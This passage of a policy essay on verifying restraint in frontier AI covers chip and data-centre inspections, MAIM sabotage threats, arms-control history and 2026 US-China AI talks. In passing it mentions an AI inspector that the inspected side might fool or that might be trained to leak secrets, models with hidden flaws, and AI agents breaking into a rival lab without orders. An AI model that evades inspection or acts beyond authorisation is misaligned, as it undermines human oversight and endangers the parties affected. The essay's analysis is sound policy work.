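Inspectors would therefore need to check how the chips were used between visits. One proposed agreement would let companies run existing models but not train large new ones. Because a recursion could run on existing models, inspectors would also need to know what those models were working on. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that many companies already use software to detect prohibited uses of their models. Companies could fairly easily set it to detect AI research too,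 but it would be very hard for them to prove to outside inspectors that the software had checked every use of their models.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a partial solution. Inspectors would record a time-stamped fingerprint, or hash, of all data entering and leaving a data centre. A hash is a short code computed from the data, and finding different data that produce the same code is practically impossible. The owner would later have to show that its declared work matched the recorded traffic. Neither side would have to trust the other's chips, but the inspectors would have to be certain they had found every connection. They would also need to know that the declared work accounted for all the chips' time, since a recursion inside one building might send out very little data.

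Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI could inspect a project's code and commands on site and report only whether the project complied. They call the idea "speculative but increasingly plausible". Unlike a human inspector, who might leave remembering trade secrets, the AI could stay in the building. But both sides would have reason to distrust it, because the inspecting side might have trained it to leak secrets and the inspected side might have found a way to fool it. Both could examine the AI beforehand, but engineers cannot yet reliably find hidden flaws in a model.

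Location checks and inspections are therefore much closer to use than the methods that could identify a recursion. Even the favourable ratings are mostly judgements about technology and do not show that the United States or China would let the other's inspectors in.

Verifying restraint may be the harder problem. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because monitoring thorough enough to prove compliance can also expose a state to attack. Under MAIM, an inspector's map of a data centre would also help a saboteur.

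### The circularity objection

MIRI considers using threats to obtain inspections circular, because a state that needs inspections to monitor its red line cannot obtain them by threatening to enforce that line.

The objection is strong but incomplete, because a threat based on poor intelligence can still frighten a state. In the earlier example, the honest state accepted inspections because its rival might attack it by mistake. But suppose spies are so unreliable that an ordinary programme has a 10% chance of being attacked and a secret bid has a 15% chance. A state making a secret bid might accept that risk rather than let inspectors expose it. Crude threats may therefore lead to inspections mainly in the states that least need inspecting.

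MIRI suggests threatening assets with no clear connection to dangerous AI. A state could then demand inspections without first proving that its rival had crossed a line. But MIRI warns that transparency obtained this way would need the utmost scrutiny before anyone could trust it. MIRI prefers an earlier red line at chips or compute, which would avoid the problem because states can already observe those fairly well.

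Trade offers an alternative to threats of attack. A government that sells advanced chips can require buyers to accept location checks, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* argues that this would also test methods for later international agreements. But the United States would learn more about China's chips than China would learn about America's, so China might reject the arrangement as a basis for mutual inspection. American influence may also be shrinking. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it can buy under licence, because it was developing its own (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

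States can also offer something in return, such as a share of AI's benefits or a promise not to attack. MIRI recommends studying such offers alongside threats. Offers would help with the circularity because a state can reward a rival for opening a data centre to inspection without first knowing what is inside.

### Agreement as an alternative to sabotage

Barnett and Scher would begin with an agreement instead of a standoff. Their "Off Switch" includes all the technical, legal and institutional arrangements that states would need to halt dangerous AI development. States could build it before agreeing to use it. A Halt, their term for a global moratorium on frontier AI, would then last until researchers had good reason to think development could continue safely, which might take decades.

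They compare this with a world in which states slow AI by threatening sabotage:

| | Off Switch and Halt | Threat of Sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of losing control | Low | Medium |
| Risk of misuse | Low | Low |
| Risk of war | Low | High |
| Risk of locking in a bad political order | Medium | Medium |
| Main advantage | Careful development | Needs little cooperation |
| Main drawback | Hard to achieve | May be unstable and escalate |

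These ratings come from people who favour a halt. The low rating for war risk also seems to assume that states have already reached an agreement and mostly keep it. If a major power refused to join, the others might have to choose between tolerating its project and attacking it, much as they would under MAIM. Barnett and Scher partly connect the two approaches by asking how promises of non-aggression or shared benefits might turn a sabotage regime into an agreement.

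Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that geopolitical rivals can cooperate substantially, as they did in the Cold War. A cautious developer ordinarily risks falling behind a reckless one, but caution would become an advantage if states punished violations of a safety agreement heavily enough. States could also begin with less ambitious cooperation, such as joint research on AI safety or on preventing misuse, without first deciding whether to halt development.

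This is a good argument against assuming a race is inevitable. It does not show that an agreement is likely, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open. Joint safety research would also do little to reassure a government that feared a secret recursion.

### Did nuclear threats lead to arms control?

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a direct communications link, and in August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The crisis probably helped, but test-ban talks had begun in 1958, and public alarm about radioactive fallout gave leaders another reason to sign.

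The treaty left out underground tests largely because the two sides could not agree on inspections, even after the scare of the Cuban Missile Crisis. The United States wanted seven a year, and the Soviet Union, which suspected that inspectors would spy, offered up to three.

Limits on missiles took much longer. The Soviet Union increased its intercontinental missiles from a few dozen in 1962 to about 1,500 in 1972, when it and the United States signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and an interim agreement that froze the number of missile launchers. By then the Soviet Union had caught up, so a freeze no longer meant accepting inferiority. Each side verified compliance with its own satellites and promised not to interfere with the other's. Neither agreement provided for on-site inspections, and the superpowers did not agree to regular inspections of missile sites until 1987. Hendrycks and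 colleagues also cite the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed observation flights, but states signed it only in 1992, after the Cold War ended.

Mutual vulnerability therefore did contribute to arms control, but through fear of nuclear retaliation, not fear of sabotage. The resulting limits applied to things both sides could already see. That offers a way around the circularity objection, because states could start by limiting large data centres and leave algorithms for later. But the 1972 freeze limited launchers and not warheads, so both sides put more warheads on each missile. A limit on data centres would similarly leave developers free to get more from each chip.

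China is the closer parallel to a state under threat of preventive attack. It rejected the test ban while Kennedy's government was considering an attack on its nuclear programme, and it tested a bomb the following year. The United States never openly threatened an attack, so the case does not show how China would have responded to an open threat. But it is evidence that two leading powers can agree on arms control without the state whose programme worries them most.

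### Talks between the United States and China

On 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced a dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents. China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

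Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) reports that Bessent said before the summit that the risks under discussion included uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups. The White House document did not specify who would run the channel or which incidents it would cover. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thought an agent's unauthorised access to computers in the other country would be a likely reason to use the channel. Both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other.

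Such a channel could be useful under MAIM, though nobody designed it for that. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese laboratory, Washington could use it to say quickly that they had acted without orders. China would still have to decide whether to believe this, and the agents' owner might not know at first what they had done, as in the Hugging Face break-in.

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but it is unclear whether officials held a formal session of the dialogue there.

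According to Bessent, the two presidents agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement was not in any written statement after the talks. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that China's account mentioned keeping AI under human control but no specific limits on military systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The understanding does not restrict AI development, so it would not prevent a recursion. The presidents were due to meet again in Miami in December.

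In these accounts, officials spoke of accidents, non-state attackers and misunderstandings, but not of a rival sabotaging their AI projects. They might keep such a fear secret, but American policy does not suggest a strong one. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, which gives China more reason to fear falling behind. Bessent also said American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

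### Calls to slow down

Some of the people building AI have also called for restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Their work could give governments practice in inspecting laboratories, but evaluators chosen by a company might not satisfy a foreign rival.

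On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote the original MAIM proposal and is now Meta's chief AI officer, published the essay *Superintelligence is Arriving*. He found it "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" over a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people, and urged AI researchers to leave their "default path". In the passages VOA quotes, he appeals to the fear of losing control, which would be a reason for restraint even if no rival threatened sabotage.
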